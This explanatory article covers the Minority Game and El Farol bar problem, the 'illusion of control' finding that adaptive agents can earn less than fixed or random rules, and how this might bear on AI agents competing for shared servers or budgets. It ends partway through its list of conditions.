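# The Minority Game's illusion of control and AI agents that adapt to one another

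## The Minority Game and the question about AI agents

The Minority Game is a repeated game in which many agents choose one of two options at once and those on the less-chosen side win. Challet and Zhang introduced it in 1997, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, as a simple model of competition for something scarce. Each agent holds a few rules, keeps score of them and plays whichever has done best. Satinover and Sornette (2007), in *"Illusion of Control" in Minority and Parrondo Games*, found that learning this way lowers an agent's payoff instead of raising it, and they called the effect the illusion of control. People now give AI agents comparable choices, such as which server to send a job to, and those agents can also react to what happened last time, which may lower their payoffs too.

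### The El Farol bar problem

The Minority Game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. The economist Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, supposed that 100 people decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise staying home is better. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks.

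No forecast that everyone shares can come true here. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. No one can deduce the correct forecast either, because it depends on which forecasts the other 99 are using, and many different forecasts are compatible with the attendance record.

Arthur therefore gave simulated bar-goers crude forecasting rules. Suppose the last five weeks drew 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people. The rule "same as last week" predicts 35, so anyone using it goes. "Same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, and "last week's figure mirrored around 50" predicts 65, so anyone using either stays home. Each person had a private, randomly drawn set of, say, 6, 12 or 23 such rules, and each week used the one that had been most accurate so far.

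In the simulations, average attendance settled at 60. Regular cycles did not last, because people who detected one acted on it and thereby ended it. Arthur attributed the stable average to forecasting errors correcting themselves. If 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would go, which would favor the rules that forecast about 30 and bring people back.

Attendance can average 60 and still be very wasteful. A bar that alternated between 20 and 100 visitors would have the same average, but 20 people would enjoy themselves one week and 100 would be miserable the next. The average of 60 also depends on people having different rules. Arthur pointed out that if every available rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 would turn up every week, and he left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules.

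### The rules of the Minority Game

Challet and Zhang kept the self-defeating forecast and simplified most of the rest. Their agents learn only which side won, without the attendance figure, and each rule names a side instead of predicting a number. The winning threshold is half the population, which makes the two sides interchangeable. In the notation that Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, use in their review, the rules are these:

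- There are N agents, and N is odd. In round t, agent i takes an action aᵢ(t), which is either +1 or −1.
- A(t) is the sum of all N actions. When A(t) is positive, more agents chose +1, so −1 wins. When it is negative, +1 wins.
- Agent i receives −sign[aᵢ(t)A(t)], which comes to +1 in the minority and −1 in the majority.
- Every agent sees the last m winning sides. The number m is the agents' memory.
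- Before the first round each agent draws S strategies at random, and it keeps them for the whole game.

(The 1997 version gave winners a point and losers nothing. That changes the scale of the payoffs but not who wins.)

A strategy is a fixed table that gives an action for every possible recent history of winning sides. With m = 2 there are four histories, so a strategy has four rows:

| Last two winning sides (older, newer) | Action |
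|---|---|
| −1, −1 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1 | −1 |
| +1, +1 | +1 |

Each row can hold either action, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. The number grows fast with memory, to 256 at m = 3 and more than four billion at m = 5. Two of the 16 ignore history and choose the same side every time. Challet and Zhang doubted that an agent could keep winning half the time by staying on one side, since other players would imitate it and the advantage would disappear.

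An agent can learn by changing which of its S strategies it plays. After each round, every strategy whose table gave the winning side gains a point and every other strategy loses one, whether or not the agent played it. The running total is the strategy's hypothetical score (physicists usually say "virtual points"). An optimising agent always plays the strategy with the best recent score and breaks ties at random. A fixed-rule agent keeps to one strategy or option regardless of recent results.

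### One round with five agents

Take N = 5, m = 2 and S = 2. The first round has no past, so the game begins with an arbitrary history, say +1 followed by −1, and with every score at zero. Each agent tosses a coin between its two strategies. The table above is agent 1's first strategy, and its third row gives −1. Suppose the other strategies and the coins come out as follows:

| Agent | First strategy's action | Second strategy's action | Action played | Payoff | Scores afterwards |
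|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 (first) | −1 | −1 and +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 (first) | −1 | −1 and +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 (either) | +1 | +1 and +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 (either) | −1 | −1 and −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 (first) | +1 | +1 and −1 |

Three agents chose −1 and two chose +1, so A = −1 and the side +1 wins. In the next round, everyone sees the history −1, +1. Agents 1 and 2 will both respond to this result by dropping their first strategy and playing their second.

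The lesson is wrong for agent 1. Its second strategy gained a point for naming +1, but if agent 1 had chosen +1, three agents would have been on that side, A would have been +1, and the strategy would have lost. The hypothetical score is calculated as if playing the strategy would not have changed the outcome, which is false in this three-to-two vote. Among hundreds of agents, one agent's choice seldom changes the outcome, though a large group that switches together still can.

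### What coin flips earn

The five payoffs in the example add up to −1, and no other combination of actions could have made the total zero. In any round, the total is the number of winners minus the number of losers, which equals −|A(t)|. An odd number of +1s and −1s always has an odd sum, so |A(t)| is at least 1 and the average payoff per agent, −|A(t)|/N, is always negative. With 31 agents, the average is about −0.032 in the best case, when they split 15 to 16, and −1 when they all choose the same side. A negative average is therefore not evidence that agents are playing badly.

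The natural yardstick is the coin-flip baseline, the result when every agent chooses independently at random with a suitable fixed probability. In the Minority Game that probability is one half. Consider one agent among 31, all of them flipping coins. If the other 30 split unevenly, they differ by at least two, so one side will be the minority whatever this agent does. The agent lands on it half the time, for an expected payoff of zero. If the other 30 split 15 to 15, the agent's own choice turns its side into the majority, and it loses for certain. Its expected payoff is thus minus the probability of an even split:

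−C(30, 15) / 2³⁰ = −155,117,520 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ −0.144

Here C(30, 15) is the number of ways to pick 15 agents out of 30. A random-walk formula on MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, gives the same figure. For odd N, the average size of the sum of N coin flips is close to √(2N/π) × (1 + 1/(4N)). For N = 31 that is 4.48, and dividing by 31 gives 0.144. An agent in this population wins about 43% of its rounds.

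The baseline moves towards zero as the population grows, from −0.375 with five agents to −0.080 with 101, so payoffs from games of different sizes are not directly comparable. Physicists often instead report the variance of A(t), which they call volatility. Moro's introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, gives two reference values for the variance divided by N. It equals 1 when every agent flips a coin, and 1/N when the agents split as evenly as possible in every round.

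When the options differ in capacity, agents choosing at random need a biased coin rather than a fair one. At El Farol, each person would have to go with a probability of about 0.6. In general, the probability is the capacity divided by the number of agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which put language-model agents into an El Farol game, uses this as its random benchmark.

### From the game to AI agents

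Satinover and Sornette took the name "illusion of control" from the psychologist Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which used it for people's unwarranted confidence in their own success at games of chance. In one of Langer's studies, participants cut cards against a confident or nervous opponent. In another, they entered a lottery with or without a choice of ticket. Unlike Langer's term, the Minority Game result concerns what agents earn rather than what they believe about their chances.

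Physicists have long seen the minority rule outside bars. Moro mentions drivers who want an uncongested road and data packets that travel faster through less-used routers, but warns that the link to financial markets is only conceptual, since the basic game lacks even a price. AI agents bring a newer group of cases. A shared deployment is a setting in which many AI agents, often acting for different users, draw on the same limited resource or environment. Two examples from recent experiments:

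- Several researchers' agents run jobs on one overnight token budget that cannot cover them all (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*).
- Sixteen agents each try to get one job through two servers of limited capacity before a deadline (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*).

Neither is literally a Minority Game. Agents sharing a token budget don't choose between two sides, and a server completes jobs up to its capacity no matter how many agents picked the other server. Still, there is reason to suspect a similar effect. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) points out that agents built from the same model may interpret a shared message alike, which comes close to the case Arthur left open, in which everyone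 has the same set of rules. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives early evidence that adaptation can hurt or help. In that study, learning made overloads more frequent when capacity was scarce and less frequent when it was ample.

The question is whether AI agents that adjust to recent outcomes do worse than they would with a fixed or random rule, because the other agents adjust too.

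Finding out whether AI agents benefit from adapting to one another requires comparing them with agents that follow a non-adaptive rule in the same setting. Many experiments on AI agents make a different comparison. Paliskara and colleagues, for instance, compared teams of separate agents with a single agent that served every user, which measures how much dividing the work hurts performance but not how much adapting does. Researchers could test the effect of adapting by having one agent stop while the rest continue, or by having the whole population stop together. An agent might gain from the first change but lose from the second.

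The word "because" is equally strict, since it requires the losses to come from agents adapting to one another. An optimising agent among 30 coin-flippers has an expected payoff of −0.144, exactly what a coin or a fixed rule would earn in its place. Past results carry no information about the next round, so choosing what worked recently does no harm there. An AI agent that misreads a status page, or that stalls and never submits its job, would do badly even if nobody else ever changed their behaviour, so its losses come from a different kind of failure.

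## How much optimising agents lose in the Minority Game

In the main example of Satinover and Sornette (2007), in *"Illusion of control" in Time-Horizon Minority and Parrondo Games*, the published version of their study, 31 agents hold two strategies each and always play the one that would have won the previous round. They lose 0.22 points per round on average, while the hypothetical scores of the strategies they hold average only −0.06. The gap of 0.16 is striking, but an agent that stopped optimising would not necessarily gain 0.16, because hypothetical scores ignore a strategy's own effect on the outcome. It helps to keep three comparisons apart:

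- The **hypothetical comparison** sets agents' actual payoffs against the hypothetical scores of their own strategies.
- The **fixed-rule comparison** sets optimising agents against agents in the same game who really play one strategy throughout.
- The **coin-flip comparison** sets a population of optimising agents against a separate population in which everyone chooses at random.

For 31 agents with a memory of two rounds, optimising agents come out behind in all three results, by 0.16, about 0.002 and 0.08. The 0.002 result comes from a very different mix of agents, which greatly affects what we can conclude from it.

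### A short window for scores

In the original game, a strategy's score covers every round since the start. In *Dynamics of the Time Horizon Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and Johnson doubted that real traders look back so far and introduced a version in which the score covers only the last τ rounds. Agents otherwise score and choose strategies as before. Satinover and Sornette used this version.

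The window τ is separate from the memory m. The agent uses the last m winning sides to look up a strategy's next action, and the last τ results to choose between strategies. With τ = 1, the agent plays whichever strategy would have won the previous round.

### Four rounds with five agents

With m = 1, a strategy depends only on the last winning side, so there are just four possible strategies. Repeat chooses the side that just won, Switch chooses the other side, Plus always chooses +1 and Minus always chooses −1. Suppose that τ = 1 and that five agents hold these pairs:

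- Agents 1 and 2 each hold Repeat and Switch.
- Agent 3 holds Plus and Minus.
- Agent 4 holds two copies of Repeat, and agent 5 two copies of Switch, which makes them fixed-rule agents.

If −1 won both of the rounds before the start, play goes as follows:

| Round | Last two winning sides | Agents 1 and 2 (each) | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | A | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1 | −1 (Repeat) | −1 (Minus) | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
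| 2 | −1, +1 | −1 (Switch) | +1 (Plus) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1, +1 | +1 (Repeat) | +1 (Plus) | +1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | +1 (Switch) | −1 (Minus) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total payoff | | −4 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Agents 1 and 2 play Repeat in round 1 because it would have won the previous round, but it loses. Switch would have won round 1, so they play Switch in round 2, and that also loses. After round 4, the last two winning sides are again −1 and −1, so round 5 is identical to round 1 and the cycle never ends.

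These two agents lose every round, even though each of their strategies is right in two rounds out of four and so has an average hypothetical score of zero. They lose because each strategy is right only in the rounds when its agent isn't using it.

Optimising does worse in all three comparisons here. The five agents average −0.4 per round, while their strategies average zero. The three optimising agents average −0.67, while the two fixed-rule agents average zero. Five coin-flippers would average −0.375, slightly better than the five agents' −0.4.

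The example also shows how misleading a hypothetical score can be. Switch and Repeat had the same hypothetical score. If agent 1 stopped optimising and always used Switch, it would indeed average zero, but if it always used Repeat, it would go on losing every round, because its own choice would now tip the close rounds against it.

### What the two formulas compute

Satinover and Sornette both calculated and simulated average payoffs. A short scoring window makes the calculation possible, because the last m + τ winning sides then determine every strategy's score and next action. With m = 2 and τ = 1, only the last three winning sides matter, and they have eight possible combinations. The game is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next combination depend only on the present one.

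For each combination, an agent is decided if it has one best strategy or if its tied best strategies give the same side. Otherwise it is undecided and tosses a coin. The number of undecided agents and the margin among the decided ones determine the probability that each side wins, and therefore the probability of each next combination. From these probabilities one can calculate how often each combination occurs in the long run.

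The formula for agents' average gain takes the margin among the decided agents in each combination, weights it by how often that combination occurs, divides by N and puts a minus sign in front. (The main text omits the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.) The formula for strategies takes the points each strategy would gain or lose in each combination, weights them in the same way, and averages over all the strategies agents hold, so a strategy held by ten agents counts ten times.

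The appendix lists the strategies of all 31 agents in one sample population, so the calculation can be checked by hand. After three wins in a row for +1, which occur in slightly more than a fifth of rounds, 22 agents choose +1 again and lose to the other nine. Averaging over all combinations gives −0.220 for the agents and −0.064 for the strategies. (Counting the coin-tossers' own chance imbalances, which the formula leaves out, moves the first figure to −0.225.)

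These values match the published −0.22 and −0.06, so the published figures probably describe this one random assignment of strategies rather than an average over many. Other examples with the same parameters give similar results. One in the appendix gives −0.26 and −0.05, and Satinover and Sornette (2008) report −0.21 and −0.06 in *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games*.

### The hypothetical comparison

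A payoff of −0.22 means winning 39% of rounds, and −0.06 would mean winning 47%. Satinover and Sornette found that agents averaged lower payoffs than their strategies for every population size, memory and number of strategies they tried, as long as the scoring window was much shorter than the time the game needs to settle down. In the preprint, they had claimed this for windows of any length. The gap shrank as the window grew. Beyond the averages, the share of strategies reaching any given payoff was at least as large as the share of agents reaching it. In any one population, though, a minority of agents did beat their own strategies.

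They chose this comparison because it is the one a trader could make. A trader can check how each of several trading rules would have done on past prices, but can't observe an imaginary market in which everybody trades at random. If the trader's real results were worse than the rules' results on paper, it would seem sensible to stop picking between rules.

Such a gap can appear even when agents don't adapt. If 31 agents choose sides by flipping coins, and each keeps score for two strategies it never uses, the winning side is random. The strategies then average zero, while the agents average −0.144. This gap is nearly as large as the gap of 0.16, and it exists only because the agents' choices count towards the majority and the unused strategies' choices do not.

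*Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, finds that in a version of the game where payoffs grow with the size of the majority, a strategy earns about one point less per round when an agent plays it than its score while unplayed suggests. Agents therefore overrate the strategies they are not playing. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) gives this as the reason they do not all settle on one strategy.

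Agents could correct for this by working out what the majority would have been if they had played each strategy. The correction is small, of the order of 1/√N, yet *Incorporating Inertia Into Multi-Agent Systems* describes much lower volatility when agents make it. It does not always remove the gap between strategies' hypothetical scores and agents' actual scores. When Satinover and Sornette had all 31 agents correct their scores, the strategies still outscored the agents when the window was 1 or 10 rounds, and the agents scored higher only when it was 100 or more.

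### The fixed-rule comparison

Fixed-rule agents lose points through their own effect on the outcome, just as optimising agents do, so comparing the two removes the bias in hypothetical scores. Satinover and Sornette ran games of 31 agents with m = 2, S = 2 and τ = 1, varied the number of optimising agents from one to ten, and averaged over 2,500 random deals of strategies. For every number of optimising agents, the fixed-rule agents did better, by 0.0018 to 0.0024 points per round. An advantage of 0.002 is one extra win in a thousand rounds. They also report, without figures, that agents who choose randomly among their own strategies beat optimising agents.

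One reading of the drop from 0.16 to about 0.002 is that the own-effect bias explains almost the whole gap, so optimising is nearly harmless. Satinover and Sornette stress instead that some advantage remains. They take this to show that the illusion is real and does not just reflect the difference between playing a strategy and watching it.

Neither reading is safe, because both the make-up of the population and the method of comparison changed. The figure of 0.16 comes from a game in which all 31 agents follow the optimising rule. In the games that produced 0.002, as the paper describes them, between 21 and 30 of the 31 agents never adapt. With so few optimising agents, there is little mutual adjustment that could hurt anyone's results.

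(The wording leaves some doubt about the set-up. The paper introduces the figures by saying that the advantage of fixed-rule agents decreases with "their proportion", which could mean either group's. In an erratum, Satinover and Sornette (2008) corrected only a paragraph about the number of strategies in a reduced set, and changed neither this passage nor any payoff.)

The sample population in the appendix suggests that the advantage can be far larger when most agents optimise. Nine of its 31 agents happen to hold two copies of the same strategy, so they are fixed-rule agents, while the other 22 optimise. The same Markov chain calculation gives the nine an average payoff of about −0.03 and the other 22 about −0.30. The gap of 0.27 is a rough indication at best, because it comes from a single deal and the nine agents' payoffs range from −0.51 to +0.51 depending on their strategy. Still, the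 gap is more than a hundred times 0.002, and it involves no hypothetical scores.

Satinover and Sornette found that agents whose two strategies were nearly alike, which left them little room to optimise, had higher payoffs than agents whose strategies often disagreed. In a typical run with m = 6 and a window of 2,570 rounds, the fitted payoff was 0.061 lower for agents with opposite strategies than for agents with identical ones.

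The advantage of a fixed rule can also reverse, depending on how many other agents keep to one. Challet and colleagues studied the original game, with scores that never expire, and called fixed-rule agents "producers" and optimising agents "speculators". When there were few producers, they broke even and the speculators lost. As the number of producers grew, the speculators could exploit their predictable behaviour and eventually did better than the producers.

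### The coin-flip comparison

By the formula in the previous section, 31 coin-flippers would have a payoff of −0.144, a figure Satinover and Sornette do not give. Their optimising agents, with m = 2 and τ = 1, have a payoff of −0.22, so they lose about 0.08 more per round and win 39% of rounds instead of 43%. With these settings, the agents would do better as a group if they all tossed coins. This difference does not depend on hypothetical scores.

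Most physicists who study the game use this comparison. Satinover and Sornette give it less weight because no agent inside the game can observe the other population. That is a fair point about what a trader would notice, but it is less persuasive about harm, since someone who could set the rule for every agent would want to know how the two populations compare.

The coin-flip comparison also has the clearest exceptions. Satinover and Sornette acknowledge that for some memory lengths, a population of optimising agents does better than one that never optimises. With a long window, the same agents can beat coin-flippers and still score below their own strategies' hypothetical results.

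### Agents that play their worst strategy

Satinover and Sornette had three of 31 agents always play whichever of their strategies had the worst recent score, instead of the best. The three outperformed both the other agents and their own strategies. They also earned a positive average payoff, which is rare in a game where the average over all agents is always negative. Their play raised the whole population's average payoff from −0.26 to −0.14. The usual explanation is that they avoid crowding, because the worst-scoring strategy is the one that the fewest others are about to use.

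Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Effects of Contrarians in the Minority Game*, found much the same result with a slightly different rule. Their "contrarians" make the opposite choice to the one their best strategy gives. In games of 101 agents with m = 2, a small group of contrarians won clearly more than half of their rounds, while the other agents did about as well as before.

Contrarians have an advantage only when they are uncommon. Once they made up about 36% of the population, they and the ordinary agents did equally well. When nearly everyone was a contrarian, contrarians won only about a quarter of their rounds, while the few ordinary agents won about 70%. The advantage also depends on memory length, m. Satinover and Sornette (2008) found that with 31 agents, worst-strategy players came out ahead only when m was below 4. When m was 4 or more, best-strategy players beat them but still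 fell short of their own hypothetical scores.

Optimising does not help an agent against opponents who choose at random. Satinover and Sornette placed a single optimising agent among 10, 20 or 30 agents tossing fair coins, and report that the coin-tossers always did better. An agent playing its worst strategy did no better or worse than the optimising one, and agents with only one strategy also did worse than the coin-tossers on average.

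The shortfall is puzzling because, under the standard rules, a lone agent among 30 coin-tossers should average −0.144 however it chooses, the same as the coin-tossers. Chance variation over the 100 runs might explain some of the difference, or the simulated game, which the paper calls only "MG-like", may have differed from the standard one. The weaker claim, that no rule can beat coin-tossing in such a population, still holds.

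## Why adapting backfires, and when it does not

An optimising agent surrounded by coin-tossers loses nothing by optimising, so the damage in the Minority Game must come from many agents optimising at once. In *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games*, Satinover and Sornette attribute it to three ingredients:

- Agents win by being in the minority.
- Agents choose strategies because those strategies were recently on the winning side.
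- There are few distinct strategies for many agents.

Together these ingredients produce crowding, in which many agents take the same action because they apply the same or similar rules to the same information. Physicists have built versions of the game that weaken each ingredient, and in several of them adapting becomes harmless or even useful.

### From success to popularity to failure

Savit, Manuca and Riolo explain the feedback in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* by following a single history through the game. Suppose each agent has two strategies, all scores are equal, and +1 won the last two rounds.

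1. The first time this history appears, the scores favour neither side and the agents split almost evenly. Say +1 narrowly wins. Every strategy that names +1 after this history gains a point.
2. The next time it appears, an agent plays +1 if either of its strategies names +1. The only agents that don't are those whose strategies both name −1, which is ½ × ½, or a quarter of them. About three quarters of the population therefore choose +1, and −1 wins.
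3. Now the strategies that name −1 gain the point. The scores are level again, and the third appearance brings another near-even split.

In the second step the average agent loses half a point, regardless of population size. The loss comes from agents whose two strategies disagree about this history, because only they have a choice to make. They roughly break even the first time the history appears and always lose the second time, averaging about −0.5 points per round. An agent whose strategies agree wins one of the two rounds and loses the other, so it averages zero.

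Points from other histories blur this pattern, but it is easy to find even when scores cover only one round. In the 31-agent sample population described earlier, +1 won three times in a row, and 22 agents then chose +1 and lost. They had just seen +1 win after the same two-round history. Satinover and Sornette write that optimising agents "adapt to the past but not the present".

The winning side therefore tends to alternate between successive appearances of the same history, rather than from round to round. In the five-agent example, the winning sides repeated the sequence +1, +1, −1, −1. A win for +1 was followed the first time by another win for +1 and the next time by a win for −1, so the alternation was perfect. Yet the winning side changed in only half of the rounds, as expected with coin flips. Satinover and Sornette call the alternation anti-persistence and treat these two ways of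 measuring it as equivalent, but they give different results in the five-agent example.

Savit and colleagues checked whether an agent could spot the alternation and profit from it in a game with 101 agents and a memory of four rounds. After every possible sequence of four winning sides, each side was equally likely to win next. After sequences of five, one side was often more likely to win. The record contained a usable pattern, but the agents looked back one round too few to see it, and none of them won significantly more than half of its rounds.

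### Few strategies, many agents

With a memory of two rounds there are 16 possible strategies, but many are nearly the same. A set of eight covers most of the variety, since any two strategies in it differ in at least half of their rows. If 31 agents each hold two strategies from this set, each strategy has about eight copies on average. When a strategy does well, several agents are likely to take it up together.

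For a memory of m rounds, the reduced set contains 2 × 2ᵐ strategies. What matters for crowding is how this number compares with the number of agents, so physicists use the ratio

α = 2ᵐ / N

A low α means that many agents share few distinct strategies. Savit and colleagues varied m in games with 101 agents and two strategies each, and compared the fluctuations in how many agents chose each side with those of coin-flippers:

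| Memory m | α | Fluctuations compared with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | Much larger |
| 5 | 0.32 | Smaller |
| 6 | 0.63 | Smallest |
| 16 | 649 | Nearly equal |

Smaller fluctuations mean more winners per round, so the same adaptive rule that loses points at m = 3 gains them at m = 6. Manuca, Li and colleagues tied both results to adaptation in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* by comparing agents that had one strategy with agents that had two. When each agent had only one strategy and so could not switch, fluctuations were spread around the coin-flip level at every memory length. Adding a second strategy made fluctuations much larger at short memories and smaller at m = 6.

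Adding agents also has different effects in the two regimes. Savit and colleagues found that at low α, fluctuations grow in proportion to N, the number of agents, so the average loss per agent does not shrink. At high α, fluctuations grow with the square root of N, as they would if each agent flipped a coin, and the average loss per agent falls.

The boundary between the regimes is a phase transition, an abrupt change in the behaviour of a large system as one quantity varies. Savit and colleagues put it near α = 0.5 on the basis of simulations. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, calculated 0.3374 for infinitely many agents with two strategies each. For 31 agents, this threshold lies between m = 3 and m = 4. Below it, no history within the agents' memory favours either side. Above it, some histories do, and some agents use them to win more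 than half of their rounds. (The threshold is not exactly where adapting starts to beat coin flips. At m = 5 in the table, α is just below 0.34 and fluctuations are already smaller than with coins.)

Giving agents more strategies raises the threshold. Marsili and colleagues estimate it at about S/2 − 0.66, where S is the number of strategies per agent, which gives 0.84 for three strategies and 1.34 for four. Above the threshold, any single agent has a reason to consider more strategies, because they help it exploit the predictable histories. But if every agent does so, the population can end up below the new threshold, where adding even more strategies worsens the group's results. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible use ruins a shared resource.

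Diverse strategies also explain why playing the lowest-scoring strategy stops helping. A low score is an advantage only if it means that other agents are about to avoid similar strategies. In the 31-agent games with m = 4 or more, few other agents hold similar strategies, so a low score is more likely to mean that the strategy is bad.

Satinover and Sornette found that agents' payoffs fell short of their strategies' hypothetical scores at every memory length m. When strategies were scored on only the last round, agents' payoffs did not show the usual improvement around m = 4. Agents therefore seem to need long score records as well as diverse strategies to coordinate better than coin-flippers.

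### When the majority wins

If crowding is why adapting backfires, then adapting should help in a game that rewards crowding. Satinover and Sornette tested this after Challet, one of the Minority Game's inventors, asked them whether the illusion of control would persist in a majority game. The majority game changes only the sign of the payoff, to +sign[aᵢ(t)A(t)], so agents win by being on the more popular side.

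They also tried the dollar game, a simple model of trading in which the payoff is +sign[aᵢ(t−1)A(t)]. An agent that buys in one round gains if most agents buy in the next, since that pushes the price up. One deal of strategies to 31 agents, with m = 2 and a one-round window, gave these average payoffs:

| Game | Agents | Their strategies' hypothetical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | −0.21 | −0.06 |
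| Majority | +0.43 | +0.08 |
| Dollar | +0.39 | +0.06 |

The effect reverses in these games because a strategy that did well attracts more agents, and those agents help it do well again. Averaged over many deals, agents had the advantage at every memory length, although it became very small at long memories in the dollar game. Agents that played their worst strategy now did worse than the others, as this explanation predicts.

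Part of the majority-game result would occur without adapting, because an agent's own vote helps its side. Thirty-one coin-flippers would average +0.144, while strategies they never used would average zero. The optimising agents still beat the coin-flippers by about 0.29. In the dollar game, coin-flippers would average zero because an agent's last coin toss is unrelated to the next majority, so the whole +0.39 is a gain over random play.

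### Very long runs

The original game, in which scores never expire, settles into a steady state after enough rounds. By then some agents have "frozen", meaning that one of their strategies has built up a lead it never loses. These agents no longer switch strategies, so in practice they follow a fixed rule. Each therefore earns exactly what its best strategy earns, which is more than the average of its strategies.

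At or above the threshold, freezing can be common enough that agents on average beat their strategies' hypothetical scores. Satinover and Sornette are inconsistent about how far this extends. One passage limits it to memory lengths at or very near the threshold, where agents come out barely ahead, while another applies it to every memory length from the threshold up. The narrower version seems more likely at very long memories, because agents there choose almost at random and a strategy still does worse when played than when unused.

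Settling takes a long time in either case. Satinover and Sornette estimate that it takes about 100 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ rounds, which is 800 for m = 2 and more than 200,000 for m = 10. They estimate that it takes much longer near the threshold, and they doubt that any real market stays the same for that long. A short scoring window rules out this exception, because old points expire and no strategy can build up a permanent lead.

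### Agents that allow for their own effect

Agents overrate the strategies they are not playing. In the version of the game where payoffs grow with the size of the majority, this bias is about one point per round. Marsili and colleagues, who solved that version, let agents compensate by adding a bonus, η, to the score of the strategy they just played. Setting η = 0 gives the usual naive agents, while η = 1 cancels the bias.

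Above the threshold, raising η from 0 reduced fluctuations gradually. Below it, the calculation for infinitely many agents gives a sudden drop as soon as η exceeds zero. Simulations at α ≈ 0.08 also showed a sharp fall. Where crowding is worst, the improvement can reach several orders of magnitude.

Such a small correction matters, even though one agent among thousands barely affects the result, because below the threshold an agent's strategies do about equally well in the long run. A naive agent keeps switching between them because each strategy looks worse once the agent starts to play it. A slight preference for the current strategy is enough to stop the switching.

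The full bonus works by ending the switching, so every agent ends up playing a single strategy. The population then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent could gain by changing its choice alone. If the others' behaviour is stable, an agent's own average payoff also rises or stays level as η goes from 0 to 1. Above 1, an agent still sticks to one strategy, but it may be a bad one.

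These results are for agents with long score records, so they do not contradict Satinover and Sornette's finding that the correction failed to close the gap with windows of 1 or 10 rounds. Over a short window, the strategies' scores usually differ by whole points, so a small correction seldom changes which strategy is ahead.

### Agents that choose partly at random

An agent could also try to predict which strategies the others are about to play and avoid them. Satinover and Sornette argue that if all agents reasoned this way without limit, they would end up tossing fair coins and do only as well as the coin-flip baseline. Agents can do better than that baseline by making their choices only partly random.

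Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, showed this with the "thermal minority game". Their agents favour high-scoring strategies without always playing the best one. If strategy a has P_a points, an agent plays it with probability

e^(P_a/T) / Σ_b e^(P_b/T)

where the sum runs over all of the agent's strategies. The parameter T, borrowed from physics, is the temperature. With two strategies one point apart, the agent plays the leader almost always at T = 0.1, 73% of the time at T = 1 and 52% of the time at T = 10. At T = 0 the rule is ordinary optimising, and at infinite T the agent tosses a coin between its strategies.

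In games of 100 agents well below the threshold, ordinary optimising did worse than coin flips. Raising the temperature reduced fluctuations to the coin-flip level and then below it, where they stayed over a more than hundredfold range of temperatures. Above the threshold, randomness did not improve results.

In the original simulations, fluctuations climbed back to the coin-flip level at very high temperatures. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000) showed in a comment on the model that this happened because the runs were too short, and Cavagna and colleagues (2000) accepted the point in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*. At high temperatures the game takes on the order of N × T rounds to settle, so 100 agents at T = 100 need about 10,000 rounds, which was the entire waiting time in the first simulations. Below the threshold, with about a million rounds,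 any finite temperature above roughly 1 produced smaller fluctuations than ordinary optimising.

The two groups still disagreed about the theory. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina held that temperature mostly changes how fast the game runs, and Cavagna and colleagues rejected that as a general claim. The dispute did not overturn the practical result, though the effect takes a long time to appear. The result concerns the population's fluctuations, and neither group tested whether one agent would gain by randomising while the rest kept optimising.

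Randomness probably helps because it stops agents with the same information from switching together, and different starting scores can have a similar effect. Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000), in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, gave each agent a random initial preference for one of its strategies instead of starting all scores at zero. Fluctuations then stayed below the coin-flip level at every α they tried, even at T = 0. The large losses at low α therefore depend partly on agents starting with no preference between their strategies. With a short scoring window, however, the initial preferences would expire along with the other old points.

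More recent work randomizes the decision to move. *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025) examines one rule in which agents on the more crowded side switch with a probability that depends on the excess. If 60 agents are on one side and 40 on the other, each of the 60 switches with probability 20/120, so on average 10 move and the sides even out. Unlike the Minority Game's agents, these agents need to know the size of the crowd as well as which side won. In a version with 101 options, of which each agent could use two, fluctuations were lowest when agents compared the present crowd with the one they remembered from their last visit to their other option. Because those memories dated from different times, the agents did not all rush to the same place, but they eventually stopped moving.

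### Three conditions to check elsewhere

Each ingredient can serve as a condition to check before attributing poor results in another setting to this feedback.

Some options, such as a road or a server near its capacity, get worse as more agents choose them. A server with room for everyone does not get worse, and a file format becomes more useful as more agents adopt it. Where popularity helps, following recent success may work, as it does in the majority game.

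**Agents move towards whatever worked recently.** Their choices have to change in response to the record of past results. Bad results and the existence of a record are not enough. If agents keep a fixed rule, or if their choices vary for unrelated reasons, recent success is not causing the crowding.

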